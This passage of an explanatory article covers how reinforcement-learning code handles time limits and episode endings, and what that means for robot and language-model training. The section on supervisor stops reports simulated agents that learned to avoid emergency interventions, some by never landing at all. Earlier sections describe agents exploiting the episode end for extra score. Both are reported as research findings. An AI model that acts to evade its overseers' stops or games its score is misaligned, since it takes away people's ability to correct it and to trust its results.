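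Separate networks also allow the clock to be given only to the value function. The value network could then predict the drop in future reward as a time limit approaches, while the policy could not directly use time as a shortcut. The value network is needed only in training, so the finished agent would not need a clock. Pardo and colleagues did not test this arrangement on their 19 control tasks.

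The clock would still affect the policy indirectly, through the advantages. If the value network had a clock, the hopper that learned to dive at the end of its episode would correctly get a positive advantage for diving just before the limit and a strongly negative one for diving earlier. A policy without a clock would be trained on both advantages for the same posture, and since most of an episode isn't close to the limit, it would mostly learn not to dive, even if the deadline were real.

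## Which horizon the agent is judged on, and what a wrong label costs

Time-awareness suits a time limit that belongs to the task, while partial-episode bootstrapping suits one that is only a convenience for training. The two methods therefore don't conflict once it is clear which kind of limit a task has, but nobody has fully settled that for the most popular benchmarks.

### One limit in two roles

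Researchers usually describe Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah as locomotion tasks, in which a robot should keep moving forward indefinitely. On that description, the cut-off at step 1,000 is an artifact of training. But researchers usually compare agents by the total reward in an episode, which counts nothing after step 1,000.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained agents on five such robots to maximize a discounted return with no time limit, then scored each agent by its average undiscounted return over 100 episodes. They treat the undiscounted return as the real goal and discounting as a way to make learning easier. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* calls the time limit artificial in some benchmark tasks but also measures success by an episode's undiscounted return.

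Taken literally, this score defines a fixed-length task. A hopper that dives for extra distance at the end scores higher than an otherwise identical one that keeps going, so the best agent for the benchmark uses a clock, which the task as described doesn't require.

Exploiting the end of an episode changes the score less when the time limit is long. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 3 per step and can double that over its last ten steps by throwing itself forward. Doing so raises its score from 3,000 to 3,030 (1%) in a 1,000-step episode, but from 150 to 180 (20%) in a 50-step episode. The score is therefore a tolerable substitute for a test of endless running at 1,000 steps, but not at 50.

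### From one flag to two

The software that most researchers used long made it easy to overlook the distinction. In older versions of Gym, the library from which Gymnasium descends, the environment reported the end of an episode with a single flag called "done". The reason for the ending was in a separate dictionary of extra information, which much learning code ignored. The usual training target was

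$$y = r + (1 - \text{done})\,\gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

so every time limit counted as a termination. When Rudin and colleagues trained their four-legged robots in 2021, they found that the popular library Stable-Baselines ignored the difference too, and they modified the Gym interface themselves.

Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corrected target:

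$$y = r + (1 - \text{terminated})\,\gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

The Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022 to show how common the mistake was. Only one, TensorFlow Agents, handled truncation correctly. Four pages are a small sample, but beginners copy their code from pages like these. The maintainers blamed missing documentation. TensorFlow Agents avoided the problem because Google designed its own interface, in which the environment returns a discount factor instead of "done".

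The maintainers considered adopting Google's design, or keeping "done" but having it store why the episode ended, as either a special true-or-false value or an integer. They rejected both ideas because old code would have kept running without an error, so programmers would never have found out that it was wrong. They also objected to the discount factor in Google's design because Gym is supposed to provide only the environment and leave the learning method to the user.

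Splitting the flag breaks old code, so programmers have to revisit it, but they can still repeat the original mistake. The migration guide's simplest recipe sets "done" to true if either new flag is true. This works for deciding when to reset the environment, but if the programmer leaves "done" in the old target, the mistake remains. For learning code, the guide recommends a longer version that handles the two endings separately.

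### When the deadline is real

The Farama Foundation counts the time limit in a fixed-length task as a termination, even though a step counter triggers it. The agent can predict the zero value after the last step only if it knows the time, so the maintainers say the state must include the remaining time. Gym has an optional component that adds the current step to the observation.

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* shows how the standard time limit works. A wrapper around the environment counts the steps since the last reset and sets "truncated" to true when the count reaches the maximum, but it never changes "terminated". If a robot falls on the last allowed step, both flags are true, and the learning code should treat the ending as a fall.

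A designer who uses this wrapper for a real deadline therefore gets the wrong label. In the Queue of Cars task from Pardo and colleagues, the driver has 15 steps to advance nine slots. If the wrong label leads the learning code to bootstrap past the deadline, the agent learns the best policy for a driver with unlimited time, which is never to overtake, because a car that stays in the queue always reaches the exit eventually. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for this task, that driver arrives on time in 30% of episodes, compared with 60% for the best policy with a clock.

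### The case that the label rarely matters

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* ranks the distinction between termination and truncation highest. Just before doing so, it cites the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which measured the effect of that distinction and found none.

They trained over 250,000 agents to study more than 50 design choices. For the part on time limits, they drew 2,000 random configurations for each of the five robots. Each configuration set a discount factor (one of four, from 0.95 to 0.999), a learning rate, the number of times to repeat each action, and one of two ways to handle episodes that reached the limit. They trained three agents per configuration, for one or two million steps depending on the robot, and averaged each agent's scores over all of training so that fast learners scored higher.

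Andrychowicz and colleagues then compared the 95th percentile of scores under each treatment of the time limit, which is roughly the best score a researcher would get from 20 random settings of everything else. The treatment made no apparent difference. They think this is because the limit was 1,000 steps, and they conclude that large limits need no special handling.

Their correction set the last step's advantage to zero and its value target to the network's current estimate, whereas partial-episode bootstrapping estimates the value of the state after the last step. The table applies this correction to the earlier pole example, with a reward of 1, a value estimate of 50, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

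| | Treated as a termination | Andrychowicz and colleagues' correction | Full bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value target, last step | 1 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Advantage, last step | −49 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, one step earlier | −45.6 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Advantage, two steps earlier | −42.4 | 0.97 | 1.41 |

The agent learns nothing from its last step, but the large false penalty disappears. The correction probably doesn't explain the null result, since it keeps nearly all the benefit of full bootstrapping.

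The length of the limit can't be the whole explanation either. Rudin and colleagues also used PPO, a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, and still got their gain of 10% to 20%.

One likely reason for the difference is that Rudin and colleagues' robots reached the time limit more often. Their full training run collects about 147 million steps across all robots, around a hundred times as many as each agent had in the other study. Robots that train for that long rarely fall, so most of their episodes end at the time limit. In the shorter runs, many episodes probably ended in a fall, and the scores included the early part of training, when falls are most common.

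The two studies also differed in how far the effect of a false ending could spread within a batch. Andrychowicz and colleagues collected 2,048 steps per update from 256 simulations, or eight steps from each, so a false ending could directly distort the advantages of at most eight steps, compared with 24 for Rudin and colleagues. Any further damage had to come through the value network.

The first explanation doesn't fit HalfCheetah, because its episodes readily reach the limit and the correction made no difference there either. When nearly every episode runs to the limit, the false endings may lower all the values by similar amounts, which has little effect on the comparison between actions. Reda and colleagues saw a large gain on HalfCheetah, but they used TD3, which learns from a replay buffer. PPO discards its data after each update, so false endings from an earlier policy can't accumulate.

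The sceptical result is therefore good evidence about PPO on standard benchmarks with short training runs. It provides little evidence about replay buffers, short time limits, or long runs with robots that have stopped falling. Since the correct label takes almost no work to implement, researchers have little reason to rely on a wrong one being harmless.

### When thousands of robots reset together

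Time limits can cause problems in parallel training even when they are labelled correctly. If thousands of simulated robots start together and none of them falls, they also reach the limit together. With 24 steps per robot in each update, a 1,000-step episode takes about 42 updates, so each update contains data from only one stage of the episode. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) found that this makes training unstable when each update uses only a few steps per robot.

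The proposed remedy is to start and reset the simulations at different points in the episode, so every batch mixes early and late steps. On difficult simulated robot tasks, this led to faster learning and better final performance. It should also reduce the effect of a wrong label, because synchronized resets put all the false endings in one update out of 42, while staggered resets spread them out.

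### Running past the limit

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* pretrains a value network to predict the returns that a policy imitating an expert gets in the environment. Returns that stopped at the artificial time limit would be too low, so the episodes run for *k* more steps.

If the error may be at most τ, solving the earlier bound on the missing reward for *k* gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\big)}{\ln\gamma}$$

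For γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 = 458.2, which rounds up to the 459 steps given earlier. The largest possible value is 100, so a tolerance of 1 is an error of 1%. A tolerance of 10 would need only 230 extra steps. The bound applies at the nominal limit, and the error is smaller at earlier steps because it is discounted further.

Only the preliminary phase needs the extra steps, which makes their cost easier to accept than it would be throughout training.

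### Falls and collisions

Even a genuine ending can create the wrong incentive, because its value of zero may be higher than the value of continuing. Suppose a humanoid robot is still clumsy, and its penalties outweigh its rewards by 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on is worth −100 and falling over is worth 0, so the robot learns to fall. A penalty of 50 for falling doesn't help, since −50 is still better than −100.

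*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for training humanoid robots, avoids this by bootstrapping at *every* ending. It then subtracts 5 if the ending was bad, adds 5 if it was good, and leaves a time-out unchanged. Falling is therefore always worse than continuing from the same position, whether the expected return is positive or negative, and nobody has to tune the penalty for each task.

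The penalty of 5 can lower the value estimate by much more than 5. In a position from which the robot always falls, the estimate *v* appears in its own target, *r* − 5 + 0.99*v*, so it settles 500 lower than it would without the penalty, as if the penalty were applied again at every future step. The method gives the designer direct control over how bad falling is, but it doesn't describe what actually follows a fall.

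Sometimes the agent continues after a failure. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a 1/10-scale racing car that recovers from collisions without human help. After a crash, a separate controller moves the car back to a position it can drive from, and the learned policy takes over again. If the learning code labels the crash as a termination, the agent loses credit for the driving that follows. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty" because it isn't in the reward function.

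The crash does have a real cost, which is the time the car spends recovering. Recovery took 38 steps on average on one simulated track. At a discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduces the value of later driving by about 32%, while the termination label removes all of it. Labeling the crash as an ordinary time-out makes the opposite mistake, because it counts the recovery as a single step and makes crashing almost free. Honda and colleagues instead discount the value after recovery by the number of steps that actually passed:

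$$y = r + \gamma^{L}\,\hat v(\text{state after recovery})$$

Here *L* is 1 for an ordinary step and 1 plus the recovery time for a crash. The full method also subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward, as Wan and colleagues did, to keep the values from growing too large. The table gives the average return on three simulated tracks.

| Track | Termination | Time-out | Actual recovery time | Actual recovery time and average reward subtracted |
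|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 | 11.1 | 47.4 | 139.7 |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 | 84.5 | 130.6 | 234.8 |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 220.7 |

The time-out label did worst on every track, and all of its test episodes ended in a collision. But a more accurate label is of little use if the learning algorithm can't estimate the resulting values reliably. The more accurate target beat the termination label only when the researchers also subtracted the average reward. With SAC as the learning algorithm, the full method improved the return on two tracks and reduced it on the third, from 256.5 to 186.8.

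The result is more surprising given how the agents were tested. Test episodes ended after 500 steps or at the first collision, so the agents got no credit for driving after a recovery. The termination label's objective is much closer to this test than the full method's is, yet the full method scored higher. Honda and colleagues' explanation is that the termination target drops almost to zero just before a crash, and the network failed to reproduce such a steep drop. When a crash only delays later driving, the drop is about a third, which is easier to learn. Training on the horizon that matches the test therefore does not always produce the best test score.

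### When a supervisor stops the robot

People who supervise a robot can often end the episode with an emergency stop when the robot does something unacceptable. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied how an agent should learn from such stops. Their agent starts with a policy that imitates an expert and receives a reward of −1 for each stop. Training also discourages it from moving far from that policy, so that it doesn't avoid stops at the expense of the task.

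Labeling a stop as a termination seems natural because the episode is over, but the label can change the agent's behavior even when the reward gives it no reason to change. Pronovost and colleagues tested the label's effect by itself in a simulated moon lander, with another trained policy acting as the human supervisor. They removed the −1 and set the added reward to zero everywhere, so the agent should have kept its original policy. With stops labeled as terminations, it instead learned to avoid them, and its success rate at landing collapsed.

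The two training targets explain why. If *e* is 1 when the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise, the target for a stop is

$$y_{\text{termination}} = -e \qquad\qquad y_{\text{truncation}} = -e + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Suppose that the next state has a value of 40. If being stopped is treated as truncation, the agent loses only the explicit penalty of 1. If it is treated as termination, the agent also loses the 39.6 it would otherwise expect to earn, and setting the penalty to zero doesn't remove that loss. The remaining loss can easily outweigh the incentive to stay close to the original policy.

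An agent can also avoid stops without doing the task. In other experiments, the supervisor stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which trains agents solely to avoid interventions, produced landers that stayed away from the ground. Landers trained with Pronovost and colleagues' method, with stops labeled as truncations, did land.

The experiments used no human supervisors or physical robots, but the incentive comes from the learning target, so it doesn't depend on who stops the agent. The incentive would reverse if the agent expected a negative return from continuing, because the agent would then learn from the termination label to get itself stopped.

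As with a time limit, treating a supervisor's intervention as a truncation works only if the agent's value estimate after the stop is reasonable. If the supervisor always intervenes in the same situation, the agent never observes what would have happened next, so it can't check that estimate.

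## Whether elapsed time tracks the task or only its usual pace

A supervisor can also pause a robot partway through its task, which uses up time without advancing the work. If the robot has a deadline, its clock should keep running through the pause, because less time now remains. If the clock served only as a sign of how much work the robot had done, it now overstates that amount. In ordinary training the work goes at a steady pace without pauses, so the two cases look the same.

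*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) used pauses to distinguish progress through the task from its usual pace. Its robot policies learned without reward, by predicting the next action in recordings of the task done correctly. This training has no value function or bootstrapping, so the study can't settle how learning code should treat a time limit. The argument about shortcuts still applies to reinforcement learning, because both kinds of training favor any input that predicts the right action in the training data. State aliasing also occurs in both, since the camera shows much the same scene before the second repetition of a movement as before the third. But a reinforcement learning agent makes its own mistakes during training, so its episodes are less regular, which may weaken the shortcut.

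### Counting with a memory filled by time

The policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Zhang and An tested them on two simulated tasks from RoboMME, a benchmark for robot memory. In PickXtimes, the robot has to pick up a cube and place it on a target one to five times, then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it has to carry a cube back and forth between two targets one to three times.

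The robot therefore has to remember how many repetitions it has completed. The main policy's memory holds 32 camera frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far, each with a time stamp giving its step number. The gap between frames grows as the episode gets longer, from about 10 steps at step 320 to about 20 at step 640. This policy succeeded in 47 of 50 PickXtimes test episodes and 44 of 50 SwingXtimes test episodes.

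### Pauses that change nothing

Zhang and An then made the robot hold still for five seconds at two points in each episode. Successes fell from 47 of 50 to 16 in PickXtimes and from 44 to 10 in SwingXtimes. In all 34 failures in PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 in SwingXtimes, the robot stopped before it had done enough repetitions, which Zhang and An call phantom progress.

In PickXtimes, all 16 episodes that required only one repetition still succeeded, because the first natural moment to press the button was the right one. None of the 34 episodes that required two or more repetitions succeeded.

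To check whether the pauses had physically disturbed the robot, Zhang and An repeated them but kept the frames from them out of memory and didn't let the time stamps advance. The robot held still exactly as before, and success returned to 45 and 47, so the harm came from what the pause left in memory.

Rolling the robot's wrist back and forth for five seconds lowered success as much as a pause did, so the harm didn't depend on the robot being still. Two half-second pauses did little harm, but two 1.5-second pauses cut success to 24 and 21.

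A single pause also hurt performance, but only if the robot still had to decide whether to stop. With one pause at step 300 of PickXtimes, 25 of the 26 episodes with one or two repetitions succeeded, since they were nearly over by then, but only 1 of the 24 longer episodes did. This makes it unlikely that the policy just presses the button whenever there is a pause.

### Changing only the clock

If the policy judges its progress by the time stamps, changing them should change when it stops, even without a pause. Zhang and An multiplied every stamp in memory by a constant and left the frames unchanged. In PickXtimes, stamps running at 1.5 times normal speed cut success from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early stops. Half-speed stamps cut it to 24, and 23 of the 26 failures came from continuing too long. In SwingXtimes, slow stamps had a similar effect, but the drop to 37 with fast stamps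 could be due to chance.

They also replaced the stamps with those of an episode of fixed length, regardless of how long the real episode had lasted. A repetition in PickXtimes takes about 139 steps, so the stamps of a 300-step episode correspond to about 2.2 repetitions and those of a 600-step episode to about 4.3. When the task called for three repetitions, all 12 episodes failed in both cases. The robot carried on after the third repetition with the 300-step stamps and pressed the button too early with the 600-step stamps.

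Song and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the timer in Sonic.

### A policy without time stamps

Removing the stamps did not stop pauses from disrupting the count. Zhang and An trained two new policies that differed only in whether the frames in memory had stamps. The policy without stamps counted about as well, with 42 and 47 successes on the two tasks, compared with 41 and 48. But the two five-second pauses still reduced its successes to 21 and 14, and hiding the pauses from memory brought them back up to 44 and 46.

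This kind of memory represents time through both its timestamps and the share of its 32 slots that a stretch of time fills. If the robot has worked for 300 steps and paused for 200, the pauses make up 40% of the episode, so about 13 of the 32 frames show nothing happening.

Zhang and An separated the two routes in the original policy by storing in memory either only the frames of a pause or only its effect on the stamps. The table gives the number of successes in 50 episodes.

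| What the pauses change in memory | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no pauses) | 47 | 44 |
| Frames and stamps | 16 | 10 |
| Stamps only | 17 | 28 |
| Frames only | 25 | 27 |
| Nothing (pauses hidden) | 45 | 47 |

In PickXtimes, the stamps alone do all the damage. In SwingXtimes, each route does about half.

For the policy without stamps, the content of the pause frames doesn't seem to matter. Replacing them all with the last frame before the first pause left success at 17 and 13. Filling the same number of slots with extra copies of frames that show the robot working, with no pause, did no clear harm (38 and 48). Inserting blocks of identical frames without a pause made no difference at two slots, lowered success slightly at six, and lowered it to 24 and 23 at twelve. It is still unclear which feature of these blocks the policy responds to.

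The two routes also lead to different mistakes. Two 15-second pauses last 600 steps, longer than four repetitions of PickXtimes, so a policy that relies on elapsed time should stop after the first repetition even if the task calls for five. On a fresh set of episodes that called for three or more repetitions, all 29 early stops by the policy with stamps came after the first. The policy without stamps made a smaller error. After two five-second pauses in SwingXtimes, all 14 of its early stops in three-swing episodes came after two swings, as though the pauses together had counted as one swing. When Zhang and An retrained the policy from a different random start, this pattern was weaker (5 of 8 early stops).

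Pauses can also push useful frames out of memory. In another RoboMME task, RouteStick, the robot first receives a demonstration video, which shares the 32 memory slots with the robot's own experience. A 15-second pause reduced the video's share from about 24 slots to about 10, and success fell from 33 to 7. Reserving the video's slots brought success back to 32, even though the time stamps still advanced during the pause.

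### Why the policy learns the shortcut

Zhang and An measured how well elapsed time alone predicts progress. At each step of a demonstration, they guessed that the number of completed repetitions was the most common count at that step in other demonstrations. This guess was right 89% of the time in PickXtimes and 80% in SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall.

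The scripted demonstrations in the simulator might be unusually regular, so the same measurement was repeated on recordings of real robots controlled by people. Accuracy was 92% and 93% in two sets of demonstrations with three repetitions each. It fell to 62% across all the tasks in one of these collections, where the pace was less regular. These figures show that the shortcut is available in real data, but they don't show that a policy trained on the data would use it.

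Pauses are also rare in demonstrations. In three of the collections, fewer than 2% of the recordings contained two seconds or more of stillness. Training therefore almost never penalizes a policy for treating elapsed time as a measure of progress.

Reliance on time seems to develop along with the ability to count. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, one policy's successes in PickXtimes rose from 28 to 44 out of 50. When the timestamps ran too fast, its successes stayed between 23 and 27.

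### Adding pauses to the training data

If the problem is that demonstrations contain no pauses, one remedy is to add some. Zhang and An inserted one to three artificial pauses into the memory in 80% of training samples, by repeating a frame while the timestamps advanced. They also tried a weaker version with fewer and shorter pauses. Both policies were trained on a different computer from the original policy, so for comparison the table includes a policy retrained on that computer without added pauses. The last row gives results for event indexing, a different remedy that uses the original policy without retraining.

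| Policy | PickXtimes, no pauses | PickXtimes, pauses | SwingXtimes, no pauses | SwingXtimes, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, nothing added | 32 | 16 | 46 | 11 |
| Retrained, many pauses added | 24 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Retrained, fewer pauses added | 39 | 19 | 48 | 12 |
| Original | 41 | 17 | 48 | 10 |
| Original, with event indexing | 36 | 34 | 48 | 30 |

A pause no longer made a difference in PickXtimes for the policy retrained with many added pauses, but mainly because that policy had become worse at counting. It succeeded in 17 of 50 new episodes without pauses, compared with 45 for the policy retrained with nothing added. It could still do a single repetition but failed most episodes that required more. Zhang and An suggest that its counting had relied on time, and that the added pauses removed that cue without providing another. The weaker version counted better but gained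 almost no protection against pauses.

PickXtimes results vary a lot between training runs, so small differences in that column mean little. The drop from 46 to 19 in SwingXtimes is far too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

Another limitation of adding pauses is that harmless movements are harder to simulate than stillness, which only requires repeating a frame. Replaying recorded frames backward and forward would also move the objects in them, so the memory would appear to contain a real repetition.

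### Indexing memory by events

The alternative is to have memory advance only when something happens. Zhang and An wrote a program that compares each new frame with the ones already in memory. If the robot returns to an earlier position, the rest of the scene is unchanged, and the robot has not gripped or released anything in between, the program reduces that stretch to one frame. It also drops most of the frames from any long period of stillness. It then renumbers the remaining frames, so the time stamps count only those.

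This at least doubled success under pauses, as the table shows. It also raised success when the robot moved without achieving anything. Success rose from 16 to 33 with wrist-rolling in PickXtimes, and from 13 to 43 in SwingXtimes when the robot closed its gripper on empty air and returned to its starting position.

RoboMME's other memory designs mostly fit the same explanation. Two of them record something only when the robot completes a stage of the task, and 15-second pauses did not reduce their successes in PickXtimes (38 without pauses and 39 with them for one design, 46 and 48 for the other). A third keeps the parts of the image that change. Pauses lowered its successes from 39 to 30, but wrist-rolling, which changes the image without changing the task, lowered them to 21.

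Event indexing fails when real progress looks like a return to an earlier state. In PickXtimes, the robot places the cube, lifts its gripper, and then lowers it to the same cube for the next repetition. The program can treat this as no change and delete the evidence that the robot has already placed the cube. On fresh episodes without pauses, this reduced the first policy's successes from 139 to 120 of 150. The robot also sometimes did an extra repetition, which it never did without event indexing.

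The program also misses events that don't bring the robot back to where it was. It handles many short stops at random moments poorly too, because it keeps the first few frames of each stop. Such stops lowered the first policy's success to 20 and 17 on the two tasks, and event indexing raised it only to 27 and 24. Zhang and An consider stops like these the kind of interruption a real robot is most likely to produce.

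All these experiments ran in simulation, and Zhang and An scripted every interruption. The policies never paused on their own in 850 ordinary runs, so the study doesn't show how often phantom progress would occur in practice. The event-indexing program also uses information from the simulator, including a perfect outline of the robot and noise-free contact forces, which would be harder to get from real sensors.

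The detailed tests cover one family of policies, but Zhang and An also tried two policies from other research groups, both of which add to memory at every step. With two five-second pauses in PickXtimes, one fell from 50 successes to 7 and the other from 50 to 47, though the second dropped to 38 with wrist-rolling. So phantom progress occurs in more than one design, but how a memory stores time doesn't fully predict how badly a pause will affect the policy.

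### Tasks that depend on duration

Zhang and An also trained a policy of the same design on two tasks from another benchmark, MIKASA-Robo. In TimedTransfer, the robot must move an object during a particular time window, and the policy succeeded in all 50 episodes. In every episode, it acted too early when the stamps ran 1.5 times too fast and too late when they ran at half speed. With a pause of 50 steps, it succeeded in 35 episodes if the pause was recorded in memory and in none if it wasn't. Hiding a pause from memory had repaired the robot's behavior in the counting tasks, but here it made the robot late, because the window stays at the same time when the robot pauses.

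In the other task, BlinkCount, a light blinks up to five times and the robot must press a button the same number of times. More blinks take longer, so the count can be inferred from the signal's duration. The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes, and in 23 when the light was hidden but the signal lasted as long as usual. When every signal lasted 50 steps, it succeeded in only 6. The policy performed too poorly on this task for firm conclusions, but it seems to have timed the signal instead of counting the blinks. The same network appears to have used time correctly in one task and as a shortcut in the other.

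Changing the clock's speed shows whether a policy relies on elapsed time, but not whether it should. That depends on whether the right action changes when time passes but everything else stays the same.

### Phase variables

For robots and animated characters that copy a recorded movement, the right action does change with time. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated characters to walk, kick and do backflips like the people in motion-capture recordings. At each step, most of the reward depends on how closely the character matches the recording at that moment. The part for its pose is

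$$r^{\text{pose}} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_j d_j^2\Big)$$

where *d<sub>j</sub>* is the angle between joint *j* and its target. If the squared differences add up to 0.5, the character gets about 37% of the full pose reward. The same pose can therefore earn a high reward at one moment and a low one half a stride later.

The policy's observation includes a phase variable that indicates which pose comes next. This number rises from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the end. For a repeating movement such as walking, it returns to 0 after each cycle. The reward depends on the phase, so the argument for including it is the same as for time-awareness under a real deadline.

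The phase differs from the time since the episode began, though, because Peng and colleagues start each training episode at a random point in the recording. Step 20 of an episode can therefore fall anywhere in the movement, and a policy that only counted steps could not identify which pose to aim for.

Phase variables have a weakness similar to phantom progress, because the phase advances at a fixed rate whatever happens to the character. One walking cycle lasts 1.26 seconds, so a stumble that delays the character by 0.3 seconds leaves it about a quarter of a cycle behind its target. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a policy that could adjust its timing might recover more naturally. But the reward does at least encourage the character to hurry to catch up, whereas skipping repetitions to make up for a pause is not part of the PickXtimes task.

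Later work keeps the phase but gives the policy more control over it. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) first trains a humanoid robot with a phase that advances in fixed steps, then adds a component that can stretch or compress time. Fixed-step phases remain in use, for example in *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026). When the recording shows a whole task and not just a gait, the phase can also indicate progress. *ViBe* (2026) notes that later phases often correspond to later stages of the task, the same correlation that misled the counting policies.

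### Measuring time since an event

Two papers from October 2026 report gains from giving robot policies physical time in seconds. The policies in both papers learn from demonstrations, as Zhang and An's do.

*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot making tea. Once the infuser is in the cup, the scene hardly changes, but at some point the robot should lift it out. If someone paused the robot for two seconds, the tea would keep steeping, and a robot whose memory left out the pause would lift the infuser two seconds late.

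Their memory is a list of numbers that the policy updates after each observation:

$$h_n = k\,h_{n-1} + (1-k)\,\hat h_n, \qquad k = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here *h<sub>n−1</sub>* is the old memory, *ĥ<sub>n</sub>* is the network's proposed new content, Δ is the measured time since the last observation, and τ sets how quickly the old content fades. The network determines a separate τ for each number in the list, so some parts of memory change faster than others.

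For example, suppose τ is 3 seconds and the proposed content stays the same. After 3 seconds, the old content has a weight of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37, whether the robot made 30 observations 0.1 seconds apart or 15 observations 0.2 seconds apart. If the memory update used 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2 for each of those 15 observations, the weight would be 0.61, which is correct for 1.5 seconds. The robot would then wait about twice as long as it should.

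Liang and colleagues tested this in simulation. In one task, the robot had to hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. In another, a signal appeared at a random time and the robot had to pass through an opening 6 to 9 seconds later. All training used observations 0.1 seconds apart. The table gives success rates for a version built on Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

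| Time between observations | Button, measured time | Button, 0.1 s assumed | Passage, measured time | Passage, 0.1 s assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 88.0% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 s | 94.7% | 0.7% | 96.7% | 0.7% |
| Varies from 0.05 to 0.2 s | 76.0% | 12.7% | 98.7% | 32.7% |
| 0.1 s, with some gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 s | 66.0% | 0.7% | 96.7% | 0.7% |

The effect of measured time also depends on how the memory uses it. Adding it as an extra input to a standard recurrent network left average success on the passage task at 37.8%. A different kind of memory, which also used the measured time to set how far it advanced at each update, improved from 40.5% to 95.2%.

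Halving the measured times made the robot act late, doubling them made it act early, and either change reduced success on these two tasks to zero. The policy depends on its clock as heavily as the counting policies do, but here the task specifies the number of seconds, and the relevant time starts at an event rather than at the beginning of the episode. Liang and colleagues could recover the time since the passage signal from the policy's memory with an average error of 0.04 seconds. The time since the start of the episode gave an error of 0.83 seconds, because the signal came at a random moment.

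On a real robot, the new memory raised success at steeping tea for 3 seconds, within half a second, from 15% to 65% with Diffusion Policy and from 25% to 75% with a larger vision-language-action model. There were only 20 trials of each, and the baseline policies had no memory, so some of the gain may come from having a memory rather than from measuring time. The new memory also raised success on a counting task, from 30% to 75% and from 40% to 90%, but Liang and colleagues report no test with pauses on that task. Their memory keeps advancing while the robot stands still, so it might show phantom progress too.

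### Time stamps without an episode clock

*Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) uses physical time to deal with delays and irregular sensors. If an object on a conveyor belt moves two centimeters between two images, it is moving ten times as fast if the images are 20 milliseconds apart as it is if they are 200 milliseconds apart. The robot also needs to know when its next movement will take place, because the belt keeps moving while the policy computes.

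The policy receives the times when the robot made each observation and when it will carry out each action, all relative to the present. The network uses only the differences between these times, so adding an hour to every time stamp would not change its output. The policy therefore has no clock for elapsed time in the episode.

The table compares this policy with Diffusion Policy on a simulated conveyor task.

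| Condition | Diffusion Policy | Chronos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same timing as the demonstrations | 73.1% | 82.0% |
| Moderately irregular observations | 15.6% | 77.6% |
| Delays of up to 200 ms before acting | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Very irregular observations and delays | 0.0% | 32.7% |

Part of the difference comes from training, because Chronos Policy also trained with randomly varied timing. Training Diffusion Policy with the same variation, but without time stamps, raised its average over the five altered conditions from 6.3% to 26.9%. Chronos Policy averaged 63.1%, so the time stamps still made a large difference.

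In a second task, the robot had to tip an object upright using vision and touch. Varied timing without time stamps reduced Diffusion Policy's average from 48.4% to 21.6%, because the policy could no longer match images with the corresponding force readings. With time stamps, the same variation raised the average from 33.3% to 55.3%. In Zhang and An's attempt to fix phantom progress by adding pauses, by contrast, the time stamps contributed to the policy's errors.

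On six slower tasks in which exact timing matters little, the two policies averaged roughly 76% and 77% under normal conditions. With altered timing, Diffusion Policy averaged 59.7% and Chronos Policy 73.4%. When a real robot had to put a cup on a moving saucer, Chronos Policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and Diffusion Policy in 5.

This policy is unlikely to mistake a long pause for progress, because its observations normally cover less than half a second and the pause soon drops out of them. That short window also means it could not do PickXtimes, where the robot has to remember repetitions from many seconds earlier. Zhang and An suggest that a robot that needs both abilities should receive elapsed time as a separate input, and that its memory should update only when events occur, but they did not build such a policy.

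## Length caps and token budgets in language models

A language model's episodes are limited to a number of tokens, much as a robot's are limited to a number of steps. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time. When researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an episode as one complete answer, which ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length. Producing the end token is a termination, while reaching the maximum length is usually a truncation, because the model could have kept writing.

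The model's input includes all the text it has written, so in principle it could compute how many tokens it has used. It can't compute how many are left unless the prompt states the cap. Researchers often train with a cap of about 8,000 tokens (8K), then raise it to 16K and later to 32K. At token 7,900 the text looks much the same under each cap, but about 100 tokens remain under the first and about 24,000 under the last.

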